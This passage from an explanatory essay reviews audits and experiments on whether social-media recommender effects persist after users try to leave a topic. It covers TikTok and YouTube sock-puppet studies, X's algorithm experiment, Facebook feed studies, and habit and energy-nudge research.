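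This also affects the most surprising result. Feng and colleagues expected that replacing part of each recommendation list with random items would weaken the bubble. Instead, BEP fell slightly, reached its lowest point when about 30% of the list was random, and returned to its original level only at around 70%. They conclude that mild randomisation doesn't help.

But BEP is a ratio, so it can fall even when everyone's feed gets broader. Suppose the users who try get 12 categories and the others get 9, a BEP of 1.33. If random items add two categories for everyone, the figures become 14 and 11, and BEP falls to 1.27. So the finding may mean only that mild randomisation helps passive users proportionally more. A better reason to doubt small amounts of noise is that they made interests run away faster in Jiang and colleagues' simulations, described earlier.

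The measurement also depends on how closely a language model resembles a person. The simulated users' choices agreed with those of the real people they were based on about 68% of the time. They gave four or five stars in 78% of their ratings, compared with 58% for real users, and one star in 0.1%, compared with 5.6%. This difference matters for measuring escape because a bad rating is one of the main ways to tell a system to stop. Simulated users also follow the instruction to broaden their horizons in every round, whereas a person may forget it within days.

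Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaAct*, use the same name for a different measure. On live video apps, they let a feed adapt to one account, reverse the account's behaviour, and compare the mix of categories before and after on a scale from 0 to 1. This is closer to the situation of someone who wants to leave an established feed, but it shows only that the feed changed, not whether it changed in the direction the user wanted.

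### Distance, effort and time

Testing for lock-in as defined earlier requires setting a period of time and an amount of effort, and none of these measures reports both. In the urn example, the neglected topic is easy to reach, but getting back to an even mix takes thousands of recommendations.

A combined measure would begin with what the user wants. For the woman who is tired of dieting videos, the distance might be the gap between their current 60% share of her feed and the 5% she would tolerate. Entropy is a poor substitute because a feed could become more varied by adding cookery and travel while still showing far too much about dieting.

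Effort would be the number of actions of each type that a user takes and the minutes they require. Pressing "Not interested" ten times a day might be ordinary effort, but skipping videos she enjoys just to confuse the system would not. The limits of ordinary effort should come from records of what people do when they want to leave a topic, since neither a worst case nor an instruction to a language model can supply them.

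The test would measure how long it takes for dieting videos to fall below 5% and stay there after she stops making an effort. Without this last condition, a feed would pass even if the videos returned a week after she stopped pressing the button. The test also needs a comparison with similar accounts whose users view the same number of posts but make no effort, because feeds change on their own.

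The result would be a curve rather than a single score. A hypothetical curve might show that half of users get out within nine days and 80% within a month, and that a third of those relapse within two weeks of stopping. The slowest users deserve as much attention as the average. Dean and colleagues' upper bound on the difficulty of recourse is larger for users whose vectors are far from most items, so people in an isolated niche may have the hardest time getting out.

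An operator could run this test on a copy of its own system, but outsiders have fewer options. The exact calculations by Dean and Curmei require access to the model's vectors. Sharma and colleagues show that an auditor can estimate reachability by feeding a recommender different ratings and looking at the output, but this method found smaller gains for users than the full-access method did. It also requires the auditor to query and retrain the system at will. The public can't do that with any large feed, so independent researchers mostly have to open accounts and try to leave.

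## Testing whether real feeds respond when a user wants to leave a topic

In a sock-puppet audit, researchers open accounts on a platform and control them with a script. The script might play every cooking video to the end for a while, and later skip them all. Since the researchers choose every action, a change in the user's tastes can't explain a change in the feed.

The main difficulty is that researchers can't observe what the same account would have been shown if it had behaved differently. Suppose an account watches cooking videos for a week and skips them the next, and cooking falls from 40% of its feed to 20%. The skipping may have caused the fall, but people may also have posted fewer cooking videos that week, or the platform may have changed its software. A second account that follows the same script in the first week and keeps watching in the second shows only roughly what the first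 would have seen, because feeds depend partly on chance. *An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube* (Tomlein, Pecher and colleagues, 2021) found that only about 70% of recommended videos were the same when identical accounts ran side by side.

### Copying an account

Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, avoided this problem on TikTok by cloning accounts. TikTok's app sends the company's servers reports of which videos an account has watched or skipped. Kaplan and colleagues recorded these reports from one account, altered them to look as if they came from a new account, and sent them again. TikTok then had the same viewing history for both accounts, although the new one had watched nothing. If the two accounts then behaved differently over the same period, any large difference between their feeds would probably be due to their behaviour.

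To check the method, the researchers had an account watch cooking videos and cloned it four times. They requested the next 200 videos for each account without sending any reactions. The clones' feeds contained far more cooking than those of three new accounts, and the amount was statistically indistinguishable from that in the original account's feed.

The main experiment covered cooking, fitness and sports betting, with five runs for each topic. Each run had three phases of 200 videos:

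1. A new account searched for the topic and watched 25 of the results. It then scrolled through its feed, watching videos on the topic in full and skipping the rest. A baseline account skipped everything.
2. The researchers made four clones of the first account. Two skipped every video. The other two watched each video on the topic and then marked it "Not interested".
3. One clone from each pair carried on as before, while the other went back to watching videos on the topic.

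Skipping meant moving on within two seconds. A language model labelled videos as on or off topic from their descriptions, hashtags and similar information. Its labels matched those of a four-person panel about 94% to 96% of the time, but it missed about a fifth of the cooking videos, so the true figures for cooking are probably somewhat higher than those reported.

### Getting in and getting out

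The feed adapted quickly. During the first phase, cooking and betting each made up 44.5% of the videos shown, and fitness made up 38%. On the baseline accounts, cooking made up 8.5%, and fitness and betting made up 1.5% each. Someone who watches TikTok for an hour or two a day could reach this point within a few days.

Before testing all three topics, Kaplan and colleagues ran a smaller test of leaving a topic, using only cooking. Cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for clones that kept watching it, 16% for clones that skipped everything and 4.75% for clones that used "Not interested". The last figure did not differ significantly from the share in the feeds of accounts with no interest in cooking.

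The two accounts that used the button saw 400 videos between them and pressed it on 4.75% of them, or 19 videos, which is about ten presses per account. This takes little effort if the user knows where to find the button, which TikTok puts in the "Share" menu or behind a long press on the video.

Both methods might work better for a real user than they did here. The skipping accounts skipped everything, so nothing in their behaviour singled out cooking. The accounts that used the button watched each cooking video to the end, which is normally a sign of interest, before pressing it. A person who skipped only cooking videos, or pressed the button straight away, would send a clearer signal.

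In the main experiment, skipping videos and using "Not interested" both reduced the number of videos on all three topics. "Not interested" worked significantly better than skipping in three of the five runs for cooking, three for fitness and four for betting. In the remaining runs, the two did about equally well.

### When the account starts watching again

In the third phase, Kaplan and colleagues counted a relapse if the account that had gone back to watching the topic saw significantly more of it than the matching account that was still rejecting it.

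| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 runs | 1 of 5 runs |

A relapse by this definition can be fairly mild. With 200 videos per account and the researchers' strict statistical test, 25 videos on the topic against 10 would be just enough. However, they report that the topic came to dominate many of the feeds again.

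The topic often returned after the accounts stopped indicating disinterest, but the accounts had also started watching videos on it to the end again, as they did in the first phase. The paper's summary of the result mentions only the first change, which makes it sound as if the videos came back as soon as the accounts stopped objecting. A feed that shows more cooking videos to someone who has started watching them again is responding to the user, which is generally what one wants from it.

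If a topic never came back, whatever the user watched, that could be worse than a relapse. The user would be locked out of the topic, which is also a form of lock-in. So the ten runs without a relapse after "Not interested" aren't necessarily a good result. Someone who pressed the button during a bad week of fitness videos might later find it hard to get good ones back. The phase was too short to show whether the topic would have returned eventually.

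Whether a topic's return to the feed is a failure depends on what the user is trying to do. Suppose the football fan marks betting videos "Not interested" for two weeks, then watches a few on a bad evening. If he has decided to give up betting, he will want his earlier instruction to outweigh the lapse. Someone who was only tired of recipes for a while will want their recent viewing to outweigh the earlier instruction. Their watch times could be identical, so no rule based on watch time alone can serve both.

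The numbers for betting may be lower because betting videos are much rarer than cooking videos on an ordinary feed. An account can relapse only if the feed still shows it the topic, so an account that sees no betting videos in a run of 200 has no chance to relapse. TikTok also restricts some gambling content.

To test for lock-in, the experiment would need two more kinds of account. One would stop pressing "Not interested" but wouldn't watch the topic either, to show whether the improvement lasts without further effort. The other would have no history with the topic and would start watching it at the beginning of the third phase. If the topic filled the original accounts' feeds faster than the new account's, some trace of the original interest must have survived the 200 videos of rejection. The first phase can't provide this comparison, because those accounts started with 25 videos from search.

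### Some topics are harder to leave

Evidence from real users suggests that topics differ in how easily they fade from a feed. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *TikTok’s mental health ‘rabbit hole’?* (2025) reports a Washington Post analysis of 14.8 million videos in the TikTok histories of nearly 900 Americans. The Post compared how much of a topic appeared in the 50 videos before each video and the 50 after it, depending on whether the person had watched or skipped it. On average, undoing the effect of fully watching one video took 1.3 skips for cats or politics and 2.2 for mental health.

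The difference matters to people who are only sometimes interested in a topic. Suppose someone watches one in three of the videos they get on a topic and skips the rest. If these effects simply add up, two skips outweigh one viewing for cat videos, so cat videos become rarer. For mental health videos, two skips do not quite offset one viewing, so these videos keep becoming more common even though the person skips most of them.

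TikTok called the method incomplete and said it didn't reflect how its recommendations work. The Post's figures are also observational. People who skip a video may be skipping similar ones or pressing "Not interested" around the same time, so the figures may not isolate the effect of a single skip.

*Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026) compared topics using 68 accounts that ran on a language model. Each account looked for videos on one side of a debate about vaccines, climate change, the flat earth theory or US politics, and watched, liked and bookmarked the ones it found. Most accounts did the same with cooking videos, and they used the feed for about an hour a day for fifteen days.

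Half of these accounts began with 25 videos on their debate and none on cooking. Their feeds then developed very differently, with eight accounts per topic:

| Topic | Videos on the topic over fifteen days | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 6 | Cooking took over |
| Vaccines | 126 | The topic faded and cooking took over |
| Flat earth | 735 | The topic grew at first, then cooking overtook it after about five days |
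| US politics | 5,117 | Politics stayed at about 60% to 80% of the feed, with cooking at about 25% |

None of these accounts was trying to leave its topic. Those interested in vaccines or climate change lost the topic from their feeds even though they liked every video they saw on their side. Another 32 accounts began with both cooking and a debate, and cooking soon dominated their feeds. After three days, the researchers had these accounts search for and like another 25 videos on their debate, which made almost no difference. For a user who wants to follow such a debate, this is a loss of effective options that a fair amount of effort didn't reverse.

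Pecher and colleagues doubt that cooking's popularity fully explains this, since hashtags about vaccines were roughly as popular as those about US politics. TikTok may be limiting topics that attract misinformation, but if so, it did this unevenly. Accounts looking for videos that debunk the flat earth theory got an average of eight videos on the subject in fifteen days, far fewer than accounts looking for videos that support it.

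The audit also tracked which side of a debate the feed showed. Accounts that watched only one side of US politics continued to get mostly that side, and the balance didn't drift over time. Four other accounts watched and liked both sides, but the political videos they got were mostly left-leaning. On a scale from −1 (all left-leaning) to 1 (all right-leaning), their feeds moved from about −0.7 to −0.8 over nine days in January 2026. The researchers think current events may explain this.

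### What earlier tests found on YouTube

In 2022, Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, published an experiment with real YouTube users. *Meager and inadequate* describes how volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos. Each volunteer was randomly assigned to a group, which determined whether pressing the button sent YouTube one of four signals or nothing. The group that sent nothing served as a baseline because its members also rejected videos, but YouTube received no feedback from the button.

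Research assistants then judged whether later recommendations were too similar to the rejected videos. *Does this button work?*, a Mozilla study of 22,722 participants, reports that "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of these bad recommendations and removing the video from the watch history prevented 29%. "Dislike" prevented 12% and "Not interested" 11%.

In the group that sent no signal, about 2.3% of the pairs of a rejected video and a later recommendation were too similar. Someone who has rejected thirty videos has thirty such pairs for every new recommendation, so even a low rate per pair can produce many unwanted recommendations. The rate also fell over the following weeks in all the groups, including the one that sent no signal, so a user who pressed a button and saw an unwanted topic fade over a month might overestimate the button's effect.

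YouTube replied, in a statement quoted by Deccan Herald, that its controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints", because doing so could create echo chambers. This is a reasonable defence of a default setting, but a less convincing reason to overrule someone who has asked not to see a topic.

Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, got a very different result with sock puppets. Their accounts watched 40 videos on a political or anti-religious topic, then repeatedly used one method to remove it. "Not interested" worked best, removing 88% of the topic's recommendations from the homepage on average.

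The two results are compatible because the studies tested different behaviour. Mozilla's volunteers chose which videos to reject and otherwise used YouTube as usual, which may have included watching similar videos. The sock puppets pressed the button whenever the topic appeared and did nothing to signal interest in it. The button seems to work well for a very persistent user but poorly for an ordinary one. In a survey of 300 American YouTube users by Liu and colleagues, 44% didn't know the button existed.

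Tomlein and colleagues tested a slower way out. Their accounts watched 40 videos promoting a conspiracy theory, followed by 40 debunking it, with ten runs for each of five theories. They scored the recommendations beside the videos from −1 (all debunking) to 1 (all promoting):

| Theory | At the start | After 40 promoting videos | After 40 debunking videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9/11 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.07 |
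| Chemtrails | 0.00 | 0.05 | −0.15 |
| Flat earth | −0.17 | −0.06 | −0.47 |
| Moon landing | −0.20 | −0.40 | −0.42 |
| Vaccines | −0.10 | 0.04 | −0.37 |

Only the 9/11 and vaccine accounts had clearly entered a bubble by the halfway point, and both later left it. For 9/11, the share of videos promoting conspiracy theories rose from 14% to 43% and then fell to 13%. But the accounts watched each video for up to half an hour, so leaving the bubble could take up to twenty hours. They also stayed on the same subject throughout. After the second phase, 48% of the flat earth accounts' recommendations were videos debunking the theory, which wouldn't help a user who wanted to leave the topic.

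### Separating the user from the algorithm

Someone whose account ends up with extreme recommendations might have chosen the same videos without the recommender, so the recommendations alone don't show that it made the person's viewing more extreme. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) addressed this problem in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, using the viewing histories of real Americans. Four accounts watched the same 60 videos from one person's history. One then continued with what the person watched next, while the other three followed a rule, such as always clicking the top recommendation beside the video.

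The accounts that followed a rule ended up watching videos that were less partisan than the person's, especially when the person watched a lot of far-right material. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that people's own preferences mostly explain what they watch, and that the recommender has, if anything, a moderating effect.

This is good evidence that YouTube was not steadily pulling such viewers towards extremes in early 2023, when the experiment ran. However, the method separates the user's influence from the algorithm's only after the four accounts diverge. If years of recommendations had already shaped the person's tastes, those tastes would count as the person's own preference.

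A second experiment measured how quickly recommendations changed after a user's viewing did. Accounts watched 30 videos from a far-right viewer's history and then switched to a moderate viewer's history. After about 30 more videos, the recommendations beside the video were no different from a moderate viewer's. The homepage was also neutral on average by then, but it still included a few far-right videos after 90. The homepage changed more slowly for accounts that had watched 120 far-right videos before switching, much as a longer history slows change in the urn model.

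Liu and colleagues likewise found that an account's history had little effect on the recommendations beside a video. Those recommendations probably depend mostly on the current video, while the homepage depends more on what the user watched before. A topic that someone wants to leave should therefore last longest on YouTube's homepage.

### What scripted accounts leave out

Audit results can go out of date quickly. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier audits and found that the overall results had changed significantly. The researchers had to modify their code throughout the study because the platform kept changing.

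Most accounts in audits are also new. Kaplan's had seen a few hundred videos when they tried to leave a topic, whereas a real user may have seen hundreds of thousands. Hosseinmardi and colleagues used real histories but compressed months of viewing into two or three days, so their experiment can't show whether time makes a difference. Kaplan's accounts also followed nobody and had no friends to send them videos, so that experiment tested whether the profile can be changed, but not what happens when friends and followed accounts keep supplying the old topic.

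A statistically clear improvement may still be too small for the user. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Kailey Stephen-Lane, who has obsessive compulsive disorder, temporarily stopped using TikTok because videos about her symptoms were making them worse. She said clicking "Not interested" no longer seemed to work. If a topic falls to 4.75% of a feed, as cooking did in Kaplan's test, someone who watches 300 videos a day will still see about fourteen on that topic. That may be fine for recipes, but fourteen videos about her symptoms could be far too many for her. Kaplan and colleagues accept that their results don't contradict experiences like hers.

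Platforms can run tests that outsiders can't because they can randomly change how the feed works for real users. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta that lets Instagram users remove interests from a list. The paper reports that removed interests reappeared less often when the system also demoted similar videos.

Even this kind of test measures only what people see. In Kaplan's third phase, the accounts went back to watching betting videos because they were programmed to. An audit of this kind cannot show whether the football fan would do the same, or whether two weeks without betting videos would make him want them less.

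## Experiments on whether people change back when the influence stops

Scripted accounts have no habits or opinions, so only experiments on people can show whether a change in behaviour or views outlasts the influence that caused it. The ideal experiment would recruit people who had never used a certain feed and randomly assign them to three groups. One group would never get the feed, another would get it and keep it, and the third would have it for a while and then lose it. The researchers would compare all three groups some time after the third lost the feed.

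Suppose, with invented numbers, that support for some policy starts at an average of 50 out of 100 in every group. Three months after the last group lost the feed, the average is 51 among people who never had it, 56 among those who kept it and 53 among those who lost it. The share of the effect that remains is

(lost − never) / (kept − never) = (53 − 51) / (56 − 51) = 40%

People who never had the feed provide the baseline. Measuring from the starting point of 50 instead would overstate the remaining share as 50% rather than 40%. Another measurement some months later would show whether that 40% was still fading.

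It is hard to find people who use social media but have never used a popular feed. Researchers therefore often recruit existing users and switch the feed off for half of them. The result depends on what the feed had already done to everyone:

| What the feed did before the experiment | Average with the feed still on | Average after switching it off | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 50 | 0 |
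| Raised support by 5 points for good | 55 | 55 | 0 |
| Raised support by 5 points for as long as it was on | 55 | 50 | −5 |

An experiment that only switches a feed off can't distinguish a feed that had no effect from one whose effect is permanent, because in both cases behaviour stays the same after the switch-off. The longer an effect lasts, the smaller the change researchers will measure.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

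In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) switched X's algorithmic feed on for some people and off for others at the same time. In 2023, X let users choose between that feed and a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. Without X's cooperation, the researchers recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov. They randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks that summer, and paid them $2.50 for using it and returning for a final survey. Of the 4,965 people who completed both surveys, about 85% said they had used the assigned feed always or most of the time.

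Before the study, 76% of the participants used the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24% had chosen the chronological one. The researchers measured the effect of turning the algorithm on among the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed, and of turning it off among the 3,759 who started on the algorithmic feed. In each group, they compared people whose feed changed with people whose feed did not.

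The effects below are in standard deviations, a unit based on how much participants differ from each other. For political attitudes, positive numbers mean a shift toward conservative or pro-Kremlin views.

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| All attitudes to policies and current news | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Belief that the investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable | 0.08 | 0.00 |
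| Pro-Kremlin attitudes to the war in Ukraine | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Partisanship and dislike of the other party | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Engagement with X | 0.14 | −0.06 |

Switching the algorithm on had a statistically significant effect on every outcome in the table except partisanship and dislike of the other party. Switching it off had no significant effect on any of them. Neither change significantly affected people's wellbeing.

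A shift of 0.12 standard deviations would move someone from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 55th. On individual questions, people who got the algorithm were 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, and 5.5 points more likely to call the Trump investigations unacceptable. Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, told Dolan (2026, *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right*) that these effects are small by the usual conventions but appeared after only seven weeks. The effects seem to come mainly from Republicans and independents, as Democrats' views hardly changed, but the sample was too small to test this reliably.

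### The accounts people went on following

Gauthier and colleagues also offered participants a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of their feeds, algorithmic and chronological, whichever one they were using. Conservative posts were about 20% more common in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, and liberal posts were about 3% more common. Posts by political activists were 27% more common in the algorithmic feed, and posts by news organisations were 58% less common.

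People who got the algorithm began to follow more conservative accounts (by 0.17 standard deviations), especially those of conservative activists. They did not follow significantly more liberal accounts. Losing the algorithm did not significantly change the kinds of account people followed.

A follow lasts until the user cancels it, unlike a recommendation, which disappears when the user scrolls past. The extension saved both feeds, so the researchers could check what people on the algorithmic feed would have seen if they had switched back to the chronological one. After seven weeks with the algorithm, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher in these unused chronological feeds than in the feeds of people who had stayed chronological throughout. Switching back would therefore not have restored the old feed. This is the study's best evidence of persistence,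 but it concerns a change in users' feeds rather than in the users themselves.

The same data make it harder to interpret the result of switching the algorithm off. People who lost the algorithm saw more posts from news organisations and fewer from liberal activists, but the share of conservative posts in their feeds did not change significantly. If conservative posts had shaped their opinions, their views may have stayed the same because they kept seeing such posts, so the result may not show that opinions last without them. This explanation is also uncertain, because only 599 people ran the extension at the end of the study.

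### How strong is the case for persistence?

Nobody in the study had the algorithm switched on and then off again. The argument that its effects last combines results from two separate groups, one that gained the algorithm and one that lost it. Some summaries overstate this evidence. Nature Asia (2026) reports that the effects "endure even after algorithmic curation is removed", but the researchers never removed the algorithm from the people whose opinions it had changed.

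The two groups also differed before the study began, since their members had chosen their own feeds. Those on the chronological feed were slightly older, more likely to have a degree and more likely to use X for news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each group to resemble the other, and the pattern remained. But reweighting can't correct for unmeasured traits. Someone who changes a default feed may care more about controlling what they see, and may react differently when switched to an algorithmic one.

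Nobody randomised what people had seen before the study. There is no record of what the long-term users of the algorithmic feed believed, or whom they followed, before they started using it. The claim that it had already moved them to the right is inferred from what happened to the other group, for whom the algorithm was switched on during the study. Some members of that group had probably used the algorithmic feed before, since it is the default. If its effects were large and permanent, these people should already have shifted, and switching the algorithm on again should have changed them less. The earlier effects may have partly faded, or the feed may have promoted different posts at the time.

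Another difficulty is statistical. When one effect is significant and another is not, it doesn't follow that the two effects differ, because the second may simply be too uncertain to detect. Gauthier and colleagues set out a formal test of whether the two effects are equal and opposite, and their published estimates are enough for a rough version of it. If switching the algorithm off undid exactly what switching it on did, the two effects would add up to zero. For the combined index of political attitudes they add up to

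0.124 + 0.017 = 0.141

The standard error of this sum is about 0.049, so the sum is nearly three standard errors from zero and chance is an unlikely explanation. For engagement, the sum is 0.140 − 0.055 = 0.085, with a standard error of about 0.065. That is only 1.3 standard errors from zero, so the effect on engagement may well be fully reversible. The evidence for asymmetry is reasonably good for political attitudes and weak for engagement, but in both cases it comes from comparing different people.

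Four academics commented on the study for Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), and all praised its rigour. Belén Laspra, a philosopher at the University of Oviedo, thought the persistence hypothesis was probably its most significant contribution, but noted that unobserved traits could affect both which feed people choose and how they respond to it. The sociologist Celia Díaz Catalán pointed out that nobody knows whether the effect grows or fades in the long term. Walter Quattrociocchi, who studies complex systems at Sapienza University of Rome, thought the algorithm had shifted users' views by amplifying engaging posts, which happened to be conservative, and that it could push opinion in another direction elsewhere.

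Even if the proposed explanation is right, it describes hysteresis more clearly than lock-in, because a user who wants to stop seeing posts from a few activists can unfollow them in minutes. The harder case is a user who now agrees with those activists and sees no reason to unfollow them. No one has tested whether that user's opinions would drift back if the posts stopped.

### Why the Facebook and Instagram result is ambiguous

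In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the default feeds of a sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones during the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw fewer uncivil posts and more posts from moderate friends. After three months, the change had not significantly affected their political knowledge, polarisation or other key attitudes.

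This experiment only switched the Facebook and Instagram algorithms off, often after people had used them for years. Its result closely resembles what happened on X when people lost the algorithm, and switching the algorithm on there did have an effect. The Facebook and Instagram algorithms may therefore have had no effect on political attitudes, or they may have had one that three months without them couldn't undo. Either way, the result is good evidence against the popular hope that turning off the algorithm will quickly make people less polarised.

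*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* has the same limitation, because its experiment reduced an influence that people had already experienced and did not introduce it to anyone new. In that experiment, also from 2020, researchers cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 Facebook users. This had no detectable effect on eight measures of attitudes, including polarisation and belief in false claims.

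*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* notes that Guess and colleagues could not capture how ranking algorithms change what people post. In the same paper, Twitter users reported their feelings after each political tweet, and tweets chosen by the algorithm left them warmer towards their own side and colder towards the other than tweets from a chronological feed did. These immediate reactions may be gone by the time people are surveyed three months later.

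Leaving a platform completely may change people more than changing its feed does. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which people who deactivated Facebook became less politically polarised. A similar study in 2020 found fewer net votes for Trump among people who deactivated, though the effect missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance. Deactivation removes posts from followed accounts as well as recommended posts, so these results fit the idea that the accounts people follow sustain the change. But deactivation also removes friends' posts and frees up an hour or so, and either could affect people's politics.

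### Twenty-three minutes of YouTube

Other experiments have applied an influence very briefly. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 people, using an imitation of YouTube whose recommendations the researchers controlled. Making the recommendations more partisan for some participants had little effect on their attitudes. According to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, people watched for an average of 23 minutes before the survey.

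These experiments avoid the problem of switching an influence off, because they add one instead. Their weakness is that participants' exposure was brief. Someone who used X for half an hour a day during the seven-week study would have had more than 24 hours of exposure, over sixty times as much as participants in these experiments. Most participants had presumably also used the real YouTube before, so its recommendations may already have had whatever effect they could. *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (Liu, Baum and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, acknowledges practical limits on the size of effect that academic experiments can detect.

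A single session of partisan recommendations probably doesn't change people much, though people often describe such "rabbit holes" as if one evening were enough. We can't learn from this whether people change back, because there was probably little change to reverse.

### Paying people to use their phones less

Habits may behave differently from opinions. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones and installed an app that recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers offered a randomly chosen group $2.50 for each hour participants cut from this use over three weeks. They then stopped the payments and kept measuring use.

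| Period | Reduction compared with people not offered the payment |
|---|---|
| Three weeks with the payment | 56 minutes a day |
| First three weeks after it ended | 19 minutes a day |
| Next three weeks | 12 minutes a day |

The payment cut use by 39%, from an average of about 2.4 hours a day. About two-thirds of the reduction disappeared in the first period after the payment ended, and about a fifth remained in the last period. If the reduction had kept shrinking at the same rate, it would have been about five minutes a day after another six weeks.

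Allcott and colleagues interpret the part of the reduction that outlasted the payment as evidence of habit. In their model, using the apps adds to a stock of past use, which makes people want to use them more in the next period, and the stock gradually decays. Three weeks of lighter use reduced the stock, so people wanted the apps less for a while. The same mechanism works in the other direction, so an engaging feed could produce heavier use that continues by itself.

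This experiment introduced a payment, withdrew it, waited, and compared the results with those of people who had not received it. The researchers did not vary the feed, and the apps stayed on people's phones throughout and could still draw them back. The return to heavier use could therefore come from old habits, from whatever the apps recommended or sent, or from liking the apps. The results show that a three-week cut in use mostly wears off if the apps remain, but not how quickly the habit would fade if the apps were gone.

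Participants predicted their use after the payment quite accurately, including the part of the reduction that would remain. Yet people who knew three weeks ahead that they would get the payment barely cut back beforehand. Their response was only about 12% of what the model predicts for people who plan around their habits. People can therefore understand that scrolling today will make it harder to resist tomorrow without taking this into account when they decide how much to scroll.

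Allcott and colleagues also let a randomly chosen group of participants, selected independently of who was offered the payment, set daily time limits for each app. In most cases, they couldn't immediately override these limits. The limits reduced their use by 22 minutes a day over twelve weeks, and the effect shrank only slightly during that time. The payment's effect faded because the payment ended, whereas the limits stayed available for as long as people wanted them. Using a model, Allcott and colleagues estimate that removing self-control problems would cut use by 48 minutes a day, or 31%, because using the apps less now also weakens the habit later. This long-run estimate depends on assumptions about how habits decay, and the experiment took place early in the coronavirus pandemic with people who had volunteered to join.

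### Letters about electricity

One of the longest experiments on what happens after a nudge stops used reports that the American company Opower mails to households. The reports compare each household's electricity use with that of 100 neighbours in similar houses and give personalised tips for saving energy. They don't ban anything or change prices, and anyone can throw them away. Only about 2% of households asked to stop receiving them.

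Allcott and Rogers (2014), in *The Short-Run and Long-Run Effects of Behavioral Interventions*, followed 234,000 households at three sites for four to five years. A randomly chosen group never received home energy reports. The other households received them for about two years, after which the programme stopped sending them to a random subset and continued for the rest. This design is almost exactly the ideal experiment described above.

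At first, the effect of each letter wore off quickly. At one site with daily meter readings, households cut their electricity use within days of receiving a letter, then began to use more again. Among those who got a letter every three months, about half of the initial saving had gone within two months. At the rate of decline measured between the first four letters, the immediate effect of a single letter would have vanished in just over three months. After the fourth letter, the sudden cuts were only about a fifth as large, but the overall saving kept growing.

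When the letters stopped after two years, the saving faded much more slowly, by 10% to 20% a year. It faded four to eight times faster between the early letters. The average savings, in kilowatt-hours a day, were:

| Site | Second year of letters | After the letters stopped | Same later period, letters continued | Share that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper Midwest | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 64% |
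| Northwest | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 67% |
| Southwest | 0.84 | 0.63 | 1.01 | 62% |

The last column uses the formula from the start of this section and covers the two to three years after the final letter, depending on the site. Households that had stopped receiving letters still saved almost two-thirds as much as those that kept receiving them. The savings are modest, since 0.6 kilowatt-hours is about 2% of these households' daily use. Allcott and Rogers estimate that the effect would take five to ten years to disappear if it kept falling at a steady rate.

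The savings had not become fully self-sustaining after two years, since further letters still increased them by 50% to 60%. This could be measured only because some households went on getting letters.

Before this study, regulators had typically assumed that savings ended when the letters stopped. Allcott and Rogers calculate that, under this assumption, regulators would have valued the electricity saved at $41 to $63 per household, when it was actually worth $100 to $149. Guessing how quickly people change back can produce a large error, even when the behaviour is as easy to measure as electricity use.

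### Habits, purchases and follows

An effect can persist after the influence stops even if the person's habits have not changed. A household might keep saving electricity because its members have learned to switch off the lights, or because they bought a more efficient refrigerator while the letters were coming. Allcott and Rogers checked which households had claimed subsidies for efficient appliances, insulation and similar improvements. At the Southwest site, 48 in every 1,000 households that received letters had done so, compared with 44 in every 1,000 that received none. These large purchases explain only a small part of the saving. The rest must come from some mixture of habits and smaller, unrecorded purchases, such as light bulbs.

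Following families who moved house might have separated the effect of habits from the effect of insulation, because people who move keep their habits but usually leave the insulation behind. In most cases, though, the researchers had no electricity bills from after the move.

The follows on X resemble the refrigerator because a user makes one decision while the algorithm is on, and that decision keeps having an effect after the algorithm is off, without further persuasion or habit. The reduced phone use had no such support once the payment ended, which may be why so much of it disappeared within weeks. The paid reduction had also lasted only three weeks. The length of an influence seems to matter too, since the effect of one early letter faded in months, while the effect of two years of letters persisted for years. If feeds work in a similar way, people will change back more slowly after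 a decade of use than experiments lasting a few weeks would indicate. But saving electricity also saves money, which gives people a reason to keep doing it, and a narrower feed may offer no comparable reward.

Another experiment could test whether the algorithm's effect on political opinion lasts without continued exposure. Researchers would give X's algorithm to people on the chronological feed for several months, then return a random subset to the chronological feed. For half of that subset, they would also restore the list of followed accounts from before the study. If opinions drifted back only among people with the restored list, the accounts followed during the study had been sustaining the change. If opinions drifted back in neither group, the change no longer depended on what X showed them.

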